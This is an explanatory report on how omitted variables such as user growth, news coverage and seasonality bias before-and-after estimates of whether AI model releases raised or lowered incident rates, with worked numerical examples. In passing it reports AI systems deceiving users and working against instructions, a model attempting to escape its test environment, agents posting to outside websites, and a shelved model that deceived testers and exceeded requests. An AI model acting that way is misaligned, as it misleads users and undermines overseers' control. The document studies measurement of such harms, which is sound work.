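# Omitted variable bias in attributing AI incident rates to model releases

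## What does it mean to say that a release raised or lowered AI harm?

Omitted variable bias is the error that arises when an analyst estimates the effect of a cause but leaves out another factor that moves together with the cause and also affects the outcome. The analyst then attributes the factor's effect to the cause. In work on AI harms, the supposed cause is often a release, meaning the date when a new or updated model begins to serve users, and the outcome is a count of things that went wrong. The omitted factor can be a change in who uses the product, a prompt that spreads on social media, or a few weeks of heavy news coverage.

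Suppose a company replaces the model behind its chatbot. Newspapers and users recorded 50 cases of harmful answers in the month before the change and 100 in the month after. The new model may be more dangerous, but the count could also have doubled because twice as many people were using the chatbot, or because a lawsuit in the second month sent reporters looking for such stories.

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems that deceived their users or worked against instructions. They found 65 incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026, 4.9 times as many. Over the same five months, developers launched Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex, the agent framework OpenClaw and several other systems. The paper lists more capable models, wider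 adoption of agents, new reporting habits and a changed tendency to misbehave as possible explanations that its data could not separate. The researchers could partly check the effect of reporting. Posts that seemed to describe scheming, credible or not, grew only 1.7 times, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3 times, so more talk about AI is unlikely to explain the whole rise. They had no way to know how many more agents were in use in March than in October.

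### Three numbers behind every count

Here, an incident is an event in which someone says that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. A report is a record of an incident in a database, news story, complaint or company log. Incidents and reports do not correspond one to one. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports of them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Some incidents have no public report for months. After outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German developer wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, in which its own agents wrote to outside websites (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). A single entry can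 also stand for hundreds of events. The OECD's public incident monitor files news coverage of a study of nearly 700 incidents as one "AI Incident", under the title *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

Three further quantities connect what happens to what people record. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations, users or miles driven. The harm rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Reporting propensity is the probability that somebody detects and records an incident that happened. Multiplied together, they give the count:

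reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity

Exposure times the harm rate is the number of incidents that occurred, and reporting propensity is the share of those incidents that is recorded. The identity is exact when each recorded incident counts once. If a database counts every news story, the identity needs one more multiplier, the average number of stories per recorded incident, which was about 4.4 for the AI Incident Database. Abraham and colleagues name the same three factors and warn that a raw count mixes them, as do Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

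Here is the chatbot from the opening example, with invented figures for all three.

| What changed | Conversations per month | Incidents per 1,000 conversations | Share of incidents reported | Incidents | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (month before) | 1,000,000 | 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Use doubled | 2,000,000 | 1 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| Harm rate doubled | 1,000,000 | 2 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
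| Reporting doubled | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Use tripled, harm rate fell by a third | 3,000,000 | 0.67 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |

Every row after the first ends in 100 reports. When reporting doubles, the number of people harmed stays the same. In the last row, the count doubles even though the chatbot has become safer per conversation.

Each factor can change a real count greatly on its own. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story about security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes companies that put their models through hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad behaviour adds up to tens of thousands of incidents. One of Anthropic's models tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in an adversarial experiment. At that rate, the same model would make 15,000 attempts in a million runs and 30,000 in two million. Reporting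 propensity has a clear example outside AI. The US clearinghouse for child exploitation reports, NCMEC, received 323 per cent more reports of child sex trafficking in 2025 than in 2024, and links the rise to a law that required online platforms to send them for the first time.

People who study releases use three kinds of record. News-based databases collect press stories, so they over-represent dramatic events. Companies publish counts from their own logs and tests. A few laws also compel reports. California, for example, requires any company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions. The second and third kinds overlap when a company publishes the number of reports it had to file. For example, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026.

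In the first half of 2025 the figure was 75,027, so it grew by about 69 per cent in a year. OpenAI cautions that several reports may concern the same user or the same piece of content. The 2025 figure was already a steep increase, and *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* quotes a company spokesperson's explanation for it. The spokesperson mentioned new capacity to review and act on reports, which raises reporting propensity, and the growing popularity of the products, which raises exposure. The spokesperson also mentioned new features that let users upload images. Those features add exposure and may also change the harm rate, because an image upload offers an opportunity for abuse that a typed question does not. All of these changes could increase the number of reports without the model getting worse.

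### The denominator problem

Of the three factors, exposure is the one whose absence has drawn the most complaints. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that a count of harms means little unless it is divided by the number of opportunities for harm. If reported harms double in a year, he writes, systems may be failing more often, reporting may have improved, detection may be better, or deployment may have doubled. (In this report, reporting and detection both belong to reporting propensity.) Self-driving cars largely avoid the problem because regulators can compare crashes per million miles across companies and years. Almost no other use of AI has a comparable measure of exposure. For example, nearly all large American employers use software to sort job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions it affects.

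Even an analyst with full access to the logs has to choose a denominator for the incident rate. Santoro's hardest case is medicine, where the denominator could be every output of an AI system, every clinical decision that an output informs, or every patient visit during which a system is running. Each choice gives a different rate for the same injuries. The same problem arises with chatbot releases. Suppose the old model caused one incident per 10,000 messages and conversations averaged 10 messages, so there was one incident per 1,000 conversations. The new model causes 0.8 incidents per 10,000 messages, but people enjoy it more and conversations average 20 messages. Incidents per message have fallen by 20 per cent, while incidents per conversation have risen by 60 per cent. Both figures are correct, so a company and its critics could each cite the one that supports their case.

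Mengesha and colleagues tried to supply the missing denominator for one serious harm, in which a chatbot encourages a user towards suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage them. No source gives the number of Americans' conversations that end this way, so they estimated it from published user totals, OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and OpenAI's tests of how often successive models answered such users badly. By their estimate, conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to about 12 million in 2025, while those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harm rate therefore fell from about 60 per cent to about 33 per cent.

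A search of the news-based OECD monitor, by contrast, returned 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, almost a tenfold rise. Removing duplicates and general stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

The estimates by Mengesha and colleagues are rough. They assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT and that new users raise the subject as often as old ones did. OpenAI also ran its tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the share of bad answers is probably higher than in ordinary ones. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, they found a weight of 58.6 per cent for rising exposure with a falling harm rate, and 9.8 per cent for a rising harm rate. The rest could not be classified. This is decent support for a falling harm rate, and much better than the support that the count of news stories provides for a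 rising one.

### What would have happened with the old model

A good denominator turns a count of incidents into a rate, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the new model raised or lowered harm. Santoro writes that whether AI caused the bad outcomes is "a question of causal inference, not of counting."

A release raised harm if more harm occurred after it than would have occurred over the same period had the old model stayed in service. The counterfactual is what would have happened with the old model. Suppose a chatbot drew 50 reports in the month before a release and 100 in the month after. If a growing audience and press interest would have brought the count to 80 even with the old model, the release caused only 20 of the 50 additional reports. If the old model would have drawn 120, the release prevented 20 reports, even though the count doubled.

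Nobody observes the 80 or the 120. In practice, people use the month before the release as a stand-in, which is accurate only to the extent that nothing else relevant changed. Omitted variable bias is the error that results when something else did change, and a standard formula gives its size.

### Two effects with one name

"The effect of the release" can mean either the model effect or the total effect, which can have opposite signs. The model effect is how much the harm rate would change if the same users brought the same requests to the new model instead of the old one. The total effect is how much releasing the model changes the total amount of harm, including harm from users and uses that it attracts.

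The chatbot in the earlier example has a million conversations a month and would have grown to 1.2 million with the old model. The new model is a fifth less harmful on the same requests, but it also attracts another 600,000 conversations of the same kind as the rest.

| | Conversations | Incidents per 1,000 | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month before | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Month after, had the old model stayed | 1,200,000 | 1.0 | 1,200 |
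| Those same conversations with the new model | 1,200,000 | 0.8 | 960 |
| Month after, as it happened | 1,800,000 | 0.8 | 1,440 |

Incidents rose by 440 from one month to the next. Growth that would have happened without the release accounts for 200 of these, and the release caused the other 240. The better model prevented 240 incidents in conversations that would have taken place anyway, but it also attracted new conversations, which produced 480. The engineers are therefore right that the new model is safer, and the safety team is also right that the release increased harm.

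Part of the user growth in this example is a confounder and part is a mediator. A confounder is a factor that the release does not cause, but that is associated with its timing and also affects harm or reports. Growth already under way is a confounder, and it distorts any estimate of either effect that is based on counts alone. A mediator is a factor that the release changes and that in turn changes harm. The 600,000 conversations that the new model attracted are a mediator. The total effect includes them, because they would not have happened on this service without the release, but the model effect does not, because it holds users and requests fixed.

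The usual remedy, dividing incidents by the number of conversations, therefore helps measure the model effect but can mislead about the total effect. In the example, it gives 0.8 against 1.0, which is the correct model effect. An analyst who wanted the total effect and looked only at this rate would report an improvement and miss 240 additional incidents. Division does not always recover the model effect either, because it removes growth in volume but not changes in the traffic mix, the distribution of users, topics and prompts that a model receives. If people who join later are younger or more often in distress, the harm rate can rise even when the model's behavior has not changed.

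The two sorts of growth are hard to tell apart in real data. In the figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, ChatGPT grew from 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December. If that growth was even, it was roughly 10 per cent a month, so the month after any launch that year had about a tenth more users than the month before. The totals do not show how many of those extra users came for the new model and how many would have come anyway.

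The same difficulty applies to their self-harm estimates. They estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave bad answers about 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent after GPT-5 arrived in August, and 8 per cent after an update in October. Had the older model's 60 per cent applied to all 12 million conversations in 2025, about 7.2 million would have received bad answers instead of 4 million. The difference of 3.2 million is roughly the model effect, which is large. The total effect is unknown, as nobody can say how many of the 8 million conversations added since 2024 took place because newer models had made chatbots more attractive.

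News coverage that a lawsuit happens to set off in launch week is a confounder. Coverage that the launch itself sets off is a consequence of the release, but it changes how many incidents people report, not how many occur. Both estimates have to exclude this effect on reporting because both are meant to measure effects on harm.

### Who needs which answer

A developer choosing which of two models will answer its existing users needs the model effect, because the users and their requests are the same either way and only the answers differ. It needs the total effect when deciding whether to launch a product or open it to teenagers.

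A regulator mostly cares about the total effect, because the public bears all the harm whatever its route. But the route affects the choice of remedy. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that limits on deployment or access are likely to work best where exposure drives the trend, and that attention should go to the mechanism of the harm where harm per exposure drives it. A regulator also has reason to look beyond the company's own logs. Suppose the 600,000 conversations in the example had moved from a rival chatbot with a harm rate of 1.0 per 1,000 conversations. They would have produced 600 incidents on the rival service, compared with 480 on the new one. Across both services, the release would then have lowered harm by 360 incidents, although the company recorded an increase. Users do move between services. Mengesha and colleagues report that OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around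 80 per cent to around 60 per cent over 2024 and 2025.

Courts ask about harm to a particular person. In the wrongful-death suits that followed several suicides, families allege that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. The total effect of a release is of little use in these suits, because a plaintiff's case does not get weaker if the product also drew customers away from something worse. The model effect is more relevant, but it is an average. If a new model tripled the harm rate on the same requests, and still harmed everyone the old one would have harmed, then two out of three people harmed under the new model would have escaped harm under the old one. That is relevant evidence about any one plaintiff, but it does not establish whether the old model would have harmed that plaintiff too. The old model may also be the wrong comparison, because a claim about missing safeguards compares the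 product with a version that had them, and that version may never have had any users.

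## How can an unrecorded factor make a release look harmful or safe?

When something besides the model changes around the time of a release, a little algebra gives the direction and size of the error in the release's estimated effect.

The algebra is easiest in logarithms, which turn the product of exposure, harm rate and reporting propensity into a sum, so an analyst can add or remove each factor separately. Suppose the weekly count follows this equation:

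log(reports) = a + τD + γU + error

D is 0 in the weeks before the release and 1 in the weeks after it. U is a factor that nobody recorded, such as the number of users or the amount of news coverage. γ (gamma) is the amount by which log reports rise when U rises by one unit, and a is the starting level. The analyst wants to estimate τ (tau), the model effect on a log scale. If the new model cuts the harm rate by 30 per cent, τ is log 0.70, or about −0.36. The error term is random week-to-week variation that averages zero.

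An analyst who has only dates and counts has to leave U out and regress log reports on D alone. A regression on a variable that is either 0 or 1 simply gives the difference between two averages:

average before = a + γ × (average U before)

average after = a + τ + γ × (average U after)

difference = τ + γ × (average U after − average U before)

If the average of U changes by δ (delta), the regression gives τ + γδ instead of the τ the analyst wanted. The omitted variable bias is the difference, γδ.

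Statisticians call this Cochran's formula, and econometricians call it the omitted-variable bias formula (Zhang and Ding, 2022, *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*). The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) traces it to William Cochran in 1938, who credited Ronald Fisher's 1925 work. The textbook also stresses that the formula is pure linear algebra. In any data set, the regression without U differs from the regression with U by exactly this product. The algebra cannot show that the regression with U gives the causal effect, because that regression may omit another unrecorded factor.

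The bias is the product of the omitted variable's effect on the outcome and its association with the treatment, so it is zero if either is zero. Furia and Torkar (2025), in *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering*, show this with simulated data in which the treatment's true effect is 0.40. When a third variable affected the outcome but had no link to the treatment, a regression that omitted it still estimated 0.40, but with more scatter. The estimate rose to 0.54 when the third variable also affected the treatment.

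They then took 105 real software projects in Java or Python and scored each by the share of its code changes that did not introduce a bug. Python projects scored 0.052 lower than Java projects, and the 95 per cent interval excluded zero. When they adjusted for a measure of the programmers' skill, the gap shrank to 0.012 and the interval included zero. Furia and Torkar acknowledge that the example is rough. They computed skill from the same bug records as the project scores, so if a language does cause bugs, the people who write in it will look less skilled, and the adjustment will remove part of the language's real effect.

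Omitting a variable that is closely linked to the treatment may barely change the estimated effect if the variable explains little of the outcome. Hosman, Hansen and Holland (2010), in *The Sensitivity of Linear Regression Coefficients' Confidence Limits*, reanalysed data on 5,735 critical-care patients to test how far omitted variables could distort the estimated effect of a heart catheter on length of stay. With the full set of controls, the coefficient on the log scale was 0.112, or a stay about 12 per cent longer. Leaving out whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order raised it to 0.143, or about 15 per cent. A measure of oxygen in the lungs was much more closely linked to who received the catheter, but leaving it out raised the coefficient only to 0.122, because it explained very little of the length of stay.

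The formula applies to any omitted variable, whether or not it is a confounder. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, warns that the word "bias" can therefore tempt people to control for everything they have measured. The users a new model attracts meet both conditions, but they are a mediator, so an analyst who wants the total effect should not adjust for them. The primer also advises against controlling for colliders, variables that both the treatment and the outcome affect. Online searches about a chatbot's dangers are a likely example, since launches and incidents both prompt them.

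### Which way the error points

The direction of the bias depends on whether the unrecorded factor raises or lowers incident reports, and on whether its level was higher or lower after the release.

| Effect of the factor on reports | Level after the release | The new model looks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises them (γ > 0) | Higher (δ > 0) | Too harmful | A lawsuit unrelated to the launch sends journalists looking for cases |
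| Raises them (γ > 0) | Lower (δ < 0) | Too safe | The launch is in June, and students stop using the chatbot for the summer |
| Lowers them (γ < 0) | Higher (δ > 0) | Too safe | The company adds a separate safety filter to the app in the same week |
| Lowers them (γ < 0) | Lower (δ < 0) | Too harmful | The company relaxes an age check in the same week |

"Too harmful" here means more harmful than the release really is. If a release cut harm by half, an upward error may just make the improvement look smaller. The estimate points in the wrong direction only when the bias is larger than the true effect and has the opposite sign.

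Something like the first row has appeared on Reddit. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) analysed posts there about AI harms and found spikes tied to particular model releases or updates. One of its case studies covers bursts of posts by people grieving for AI companions that companies had discontinued. If a company retires an old model to make way for a new one, that grief is a real harm and belongs in the total effect of the release. But the new model's answers did not cause it, so including these posts makes the estimate of the model effect too high.

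### A safer model and 16 per cent more reports

In practice several factors move at once. Consider an invented release, with eight weeks of data before it and eight after.

The number of users grows by 2 per cent a week throughout, close to ChatGPT's average pace in 2025 in figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. We assume this growth would have happened without the release. The midpoint of the later period is eight weeks after that of the earlier one, so average log users rises by log(1.02⁸), equivalent to multiplying the number of users by about 1.17.

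A lawsuit unrelated to the release brings heavy news coverage in four of the eight later weeks, and in those weeks people are twice as likely to report an incident. This raises the log of the reporting rate by log 2 in half of the later weeks, so the average increase across all eight is half of log 2, a factor of √2 ≈ 1.41.

The new model cuts the harm rate by 30 per cent, a factor of 0.70. Multiplied together, the three factors give the change in reports:

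1.17 × 1.41 × 0.70 = 1.16

Reports in a typical week rise by 16 per cent after the release of a much safer model, but they would have risen by 66 per cent with the old model. In the formula, τ is −0.36, and the biases from users (0.16) and coverage (0.35) together more than offset it.

| What the analyst corrects for | Calculation | Apparent effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.16 | 16 per cent more harm |
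| Users | 1.16 ÷ 1.17 = 0.99 | Almost none |
| News coverage | 1.16 ÷ 1.41 = 0.82 | 18 per cent less harm |
| Both | 1.16 ÷ (1.17 × 1.41) = 0.70 | 30 per cent less harm |

The second row is the most likely to appear in a published analysis, because companies announce user totals but nobody announces reporting propensity. Its estimate of 0.99 reflects a large improvement and a large rise in reporting that cancelled out, but it is easy to misread as good evidence that the new model made no difference.

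### When a correction makes the estimate worse

Users and news coverage both raised the count in that example, so correcting for either one brought the estimate closer to the truth. When two factors push the count in opposite directions, correcting for only one can move the estimate further from the truth.

Suppose a new model is exactly as harmful as the old one. Users again grow by a factor of 1.17, but the later weeks fall in the school holidays, when each user sends only 0.85 times as many messages. The two changes nearly cancel, so reports fall by less than 1 per cent. An analyst who compares the raw counts correctly concludes that the model made no difference, but a more careful analyst who divides reports by the number of users gets 0.85 and wrongly concludes that the new model is 15 per cent safer.

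*The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias* (Steiner and Kim, 2016) analyzes a simple linear setting with one recorded and one unrecorded confounder. In that setting, correcting for the recorded confounder always increases the error if the two biases have opposite signs and the unrecorded one is more than half the size of the recorded one. For example, a recorded bias of +10 and an unrecorded bias of −6 add up to an error of +4. The correction removes the +10 and leaves an error of −6.

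Clarke, Kenkel and Rueda (2016), in *Omitted Variables, Countervailing Effects, and the Possibility of Overadjustment*, report that the conditions for this problem, including opposing factors, are not rare in actual data. They also report that sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong an omitted factor would have to be to overturn a result, does not protect against it.

Analysts should still correct for users. The raw count was right in the holiday example only by luck, and nobody could have known it was right without knowing about the holidays. Analysts also need some idea of which way any factor still missing would push the result. Steiner and Kim acknowledge that such partial knowledge can sometimes show whether a correction helps. In the 16 per cent example, an analyst who knew only that coverage had increased, and that nothing else had changed, could say that 0.99 was too high.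 The analyst could then conclude, without any measure of coverage, that the new model was no more harmful than the old one and probably safer.

### Measuring the missing factor badly

Analysts often have no direct record of a factor but have a proxy, something easier to measure that is correlated with it. For example, Abraham and colleagues include Google Trends search data in their demonstration model to separate real changes in risk from bursts of public attention.

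Shaffer Shane and colleagues also used a proxy when they compared the 4.9-fold rise in scheming incidents with the 1.7-fold rise in posts flagged as possible evidence of scheming. Credible incidents per flagged post rose 2.9-fold. If the number of flagged posts perfectly tracked people's readiness to post about possible scheming, reporting habits could not explain this remaining rise. But the number of flagged posts also goes up when AI systems misbehave more, so dividing by it removes some of the real increase. The proxy may also miss part of the change in reporting habits, for example if people became more likely to attach the screenshots that made an incident credible, and the 2.9-fold figure would then overstate the real increase. We can't tell from the counts which error is larger.

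A noisy proxy removes only part of the bias, even if the outcome does not affect it. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature correctly reduced it to −0.02. They then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot the day felt. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that real temperature accounted for 40 per cent of their variation and noise for the rest. Controlling for these ratings reduced the correlation only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths 92 per cent of the time.

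Steiner and Kim give a formula for how much bias remains. Suppose that, for the invented release, the analyst corrects fully for users and measures news coverage with a search index whose reliability is 0.6. By the formula, this removes only half of the bias from coverage, not the 60 per cent that the reliability might suggest, and the estimate comes out at 0.83 instead of 0.70. It removes less because some of the index's accurate variation is just the difference between the earlier and later weeks, which D already captures. The regression therefore has to estimate the effect of coverage on reports from variation within each period, where noise makes up a larger share of the index.

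Westfall and Yarkoni also found that a moderately reliable proxy could lead to more false findings than a very poor one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced that result to an assumption that the treatment and the confounder are equally hard to measure. They showed that when the treatment is known exactly, a better proxy always leaves less spurious association. Release dates are public, so this mostly supports using even mediocre proxies here. Incident dates are less certain because, as Abraham and colleagues point out, databases usually record an incident by its report date, days or months after the event. Some of the old model's incidents will therefore count against the new one unless the analyst corrects for the delay.

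*Principles of confounder selection* advises that adjusting for a proxy for an unrecorded factor usually reduces bias but is not guaranteed to. For AI releases, the best proxies are those that incidents cannot affect. For example, the number of hearing days in an unrelated lawsuit is a better control for press attention than the number of articles about chatbot harm, which incidents can increase.

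### Counts, rates and offsets

Real incident data rarely suit a regression on log reports, because some weeks have no reports and zero has no logarithm. Analysts usually turn to Poisson regression, which models the expected count and so accepts zeros. With exposure included, the equation becomes:

log(expected reports) = a + τD + log(exposure)

The last term is an offset, a variable whose coefficient the analyst fixes at 1 instead of estimating. By fixing it at 1, the analyst assumes that doubling the number of conversations doubles the number of reports if nothing else changes. The offset turns a model of counts into a model of rates, and the exponential of τ is the ratio of the rate after the release to the rate before.

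Public health researchers routinely use this equation. Spittal, Gunnell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Population-Level Interventions and Exposures for Suicide Prevention*, illustrate it with railway suicides before and after the widely reported death of a celebrity by the same method. There were 53 in the 28 days before and 121 in the 28 days after, which gives a rate ratio of 2.28 with time as the offset. They caution that the comparison assumes there was no underlying trend and no other factor changed at the same time, which means assuming that γδ is zero.

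Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) use population as the offset in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial based on Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. They add that the offset is not essential when the population is fairly stable. A chatbot's audience can grow by a sixth in two months, much faster than a region's population.

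An offset for exposure adjusts only for exposure, so the regression cannot distinguish a change in reporting from a change in the harm rate. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* uses the same kind of model on European records of drug side effects, with the population at risk as the offset. It tests for a change in reporting after regulators put a drug under closer watch, which makes sense if the drug itself is no more dangerous than before. Someone studying an AI release usually makes the reverse assumption, that reporting stayed the same and the harm rate changed.

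The bias formula also applies to Poisson regression, with a small change: the method compares total counts rather than average logs, so a doubling in half of the later weeks multiplies the estimate by about 1.5 instead of 1.41. With users as the offset, the estimate for the invented release would be 1.04 to 1.06 instead of 0.99, depending on which four weeks had the coverage. Adding an indicator for those four weeks recovers 0.70 with either method.

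Poisson regression has another advantage over logistic regression, a common choice when a safety team has marked each conversation as harmful or harmless. According to *Regression and Causality* (2020), the ratio from a Poisson regression is collapsible, while the odds ratio from a logistic regression is not. Leaving out a factor that was the same before and after the release can therefore shift the odds ratio but not the Poisson ratio. Suppose that half of all test conversations are hard and half are easy, both before and after the release. The new model lowers the share of bad answers from 50 to 33 per cent on hard conversations and from 10 to 5 per cent on easy ones, which halves the odds in each group. When the two groups are pooled, the odds ratio is 0.56 rather than 0.5, even though there is no confounding. The difference is negligible when harms are rare.

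### Trends, and why more data does not help

In a before-and-after comparison, δ is almost never zero, because anything that rises steadily is higher on average after a given date than before it. With eight weeks on each side, a variable that rises in a straight line has a correlation of 0.87 with the before-and-after indicator, whatever its slope. The log of a chatbot's user count follows such a line under steady percentage growth, as does the balance of a savings account with a fixed weekly deposit. Omitting the savings balance doesn't bias the estimate, because the balance has no effect on incident reports. Many other things that were rising in 2025 and 2026 do affect reports, including the number of AI agents in use and the number of journalists who write about them.

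Collecting more reports does not reduce this bias, because neither γ nor δ depends on the number of reports. If the true ratio is 0.70 and the biased one is 1.16, then 100 reports before the release and 116 after give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.89 to 1.52. That interval includes 1, so the result is inconclusive. With 10,000 reports before and 11,600 after, the interval is 1.13 to 1.19, which is a statistically significant result in the wrong direction. Furia and Torkar warn that extra data can entrench a biased estimate by making it look reliable. Westfall and Yarkoni found that, with noisy proxies, false findings became more frequent as samples grew.

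If the extra reports come from a longer period, the bias can even increase. If the number of users grows by 2 per cent a week, that growth alone raises the count after a release by 8 per cent when the comparison covers four weeks on each side, 17 per cent when it covers eight weeks, and 67 per cent when it covers six months. Spittal and colleagues describe this trade-off: a longer window gives more statistical power but allows more time for trends and other events to affect the results.

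Adding the trend to the regression and estimating its coefficient from the data works if no other factor is missing. In the invented release, news coverage is missing, and the result depends heavily on when the coverage came. If it came in the first four weeks after the release, a regression on D and log users gives 1.68, far worse than the uncorrected 1.16. If it came in the last four weeks, the same regression gives 0.58.

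In the first case, reports jump when the coverage starts and drop when it ends. The regression fits that drop as part of a downward trend, so it has to estimate a large jump at the release date to match the high counts just after the release. Steiner and Kim call the underlying problem bias amplification. Controlling for a recorded factor that is closely tied to the treatment leaves little independent variation in the treatment, so any unrecorded factor accounts for more of what remains. In their model, controlling for a factor that has a correlation of 0.9 with the treatment multiplies the remaining bias by 5.3.

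The bad regression's coefficient on log users is −2.3. This is a clue that something is wrong, since it would mean that reports fall sharply as the audience grows. An offset fixes that coefficient at 1, and in this example it keeps the estimate close to 1 wherever the coverage falls.

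## Why do releases coincide with other changes?

Companies choose their release dates, and some of their reasons also affect how many people use a chatbot, what they ask it and how often they complain. As a result, temporary factors, such as a rival's launch or a burst of press attention, may cause errors in before-and-after comparisons that don't cancel out over many releases. The errors would mostly cancel out if companies chose dates at random, because these factors would be as likely to peak before a release as after it. A steady trend biases the comparison whatever date a company picks.

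### Rivals, seasons and servers

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Google had launched Gemini 3 Pro in November, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded with a "code red" that delayed several projects and moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denying that the code red was the reason for the date. She said the company had been building the model for many months, and outside testers had already used it for several weeks. Her account is good evidence that the model existed before the code red, but weaker evidence about why OpenAI released it that week. OpenAI's planned dates often move because of development problems, limited server capacity or rivals' announcements, according to reporting by The Verge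 relayed in TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*.

Simo also said that the code red had increased the resources going into ChatGPT as a whole. Google's launch therefore led to other work on the product around the time the model changed, and some users may also have switched services. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, a new lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Nothing suggests the plaintiffs chose that day because of the launch. When a company ships a new model almost every month and already faces several such lawsuits, some releases and lawsuits will coincide by chance.

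Rival companies sometimes release models on the same day. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out on 5 February 2026 (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex*, 2026). In a count that covers several companies, such as the scheming incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected from X, the two models would have identical before-and-after indicators, and no regression on dates could separate their effects. One company's releases can also fall close together. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). A comparison of the eight weeks before and after any one of these releases would therefore also include the other two.

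Developers have reasons to release quickly and to avoid crowded weeks. *Racing to Release* (2026) examines adapted versions of open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and finds that versions received less recognition from the community when they took longer to come out or faced more local competition. It is unclear how far either pattern applies to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

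Developers may time releases for holidays. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 on 16 February 2026, the eve of the Lunar New Year, and ByteDance and Zhipu AI launched new models within weeks of the holiday. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets these launches as timed for the period when people in China are most active online. If so, the holiday raises both the chance of a release and the number of people using chatbots. The dates fit that interpretation but do not establish it, especially since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also released models in those weeks.

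Seasonal changes in usage can distort a before-and-after comparison even if nobody timed the release around them. In the United States, ChatGPT receives more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year and a little over 180 million in summer, according to OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026). GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so comparing the months before and after its release means comparing summer holidays with term time. Homework questions rarely lead to conversations about self-harm, so the extra messages would lower the rate of self-harm incidents per message and make a late-summer release look safer. They would also raise the rate of complaints about cheating.

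Computing capacity is the explanation with the least public evidence, little more than the reporting relayed by TMTPost. The likely mechanism is that a company that waits for new servers before launching a model can also raise usage limits or admit more users on the same day, so exposure jumps at the release date.

### When harm decides the date

Safety problems can also delay or prevent a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what testers asked without checking with them. OpenAI had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves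 new AI model after internal safety tests*).

Decisions like this protect users, but they also mean that incident databases cover only the models that passed. An average over past releases is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave if a company skipped the tests. Passing a test also involves some luck. Suppose ten equally deceptive models take a noisy test and the company releases the three with the best scores. Those three will probably look worse in use than they did in the test, although nothing about them has changed. An analyst who compared test results with later incidents might wrongly conclude that the models had deteriorated after launch.

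Companies also ship updates because harm has already occurred, and those updates tend to look better than they are.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. Suppose the number of incident reports about a chatbot each month is equally likely to be 70, 85, 100, 115 or 130, whatever it was the month before. The company ships a fix whenever the count reaches 130. Even if the fix does nothing, the next month's count will average 100, which is 23 per cent lower. The count will fall four times out of five and stay the same otherwise.

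| What the fix does to the harm rate | Average reports in the next month | Average change from the peak |
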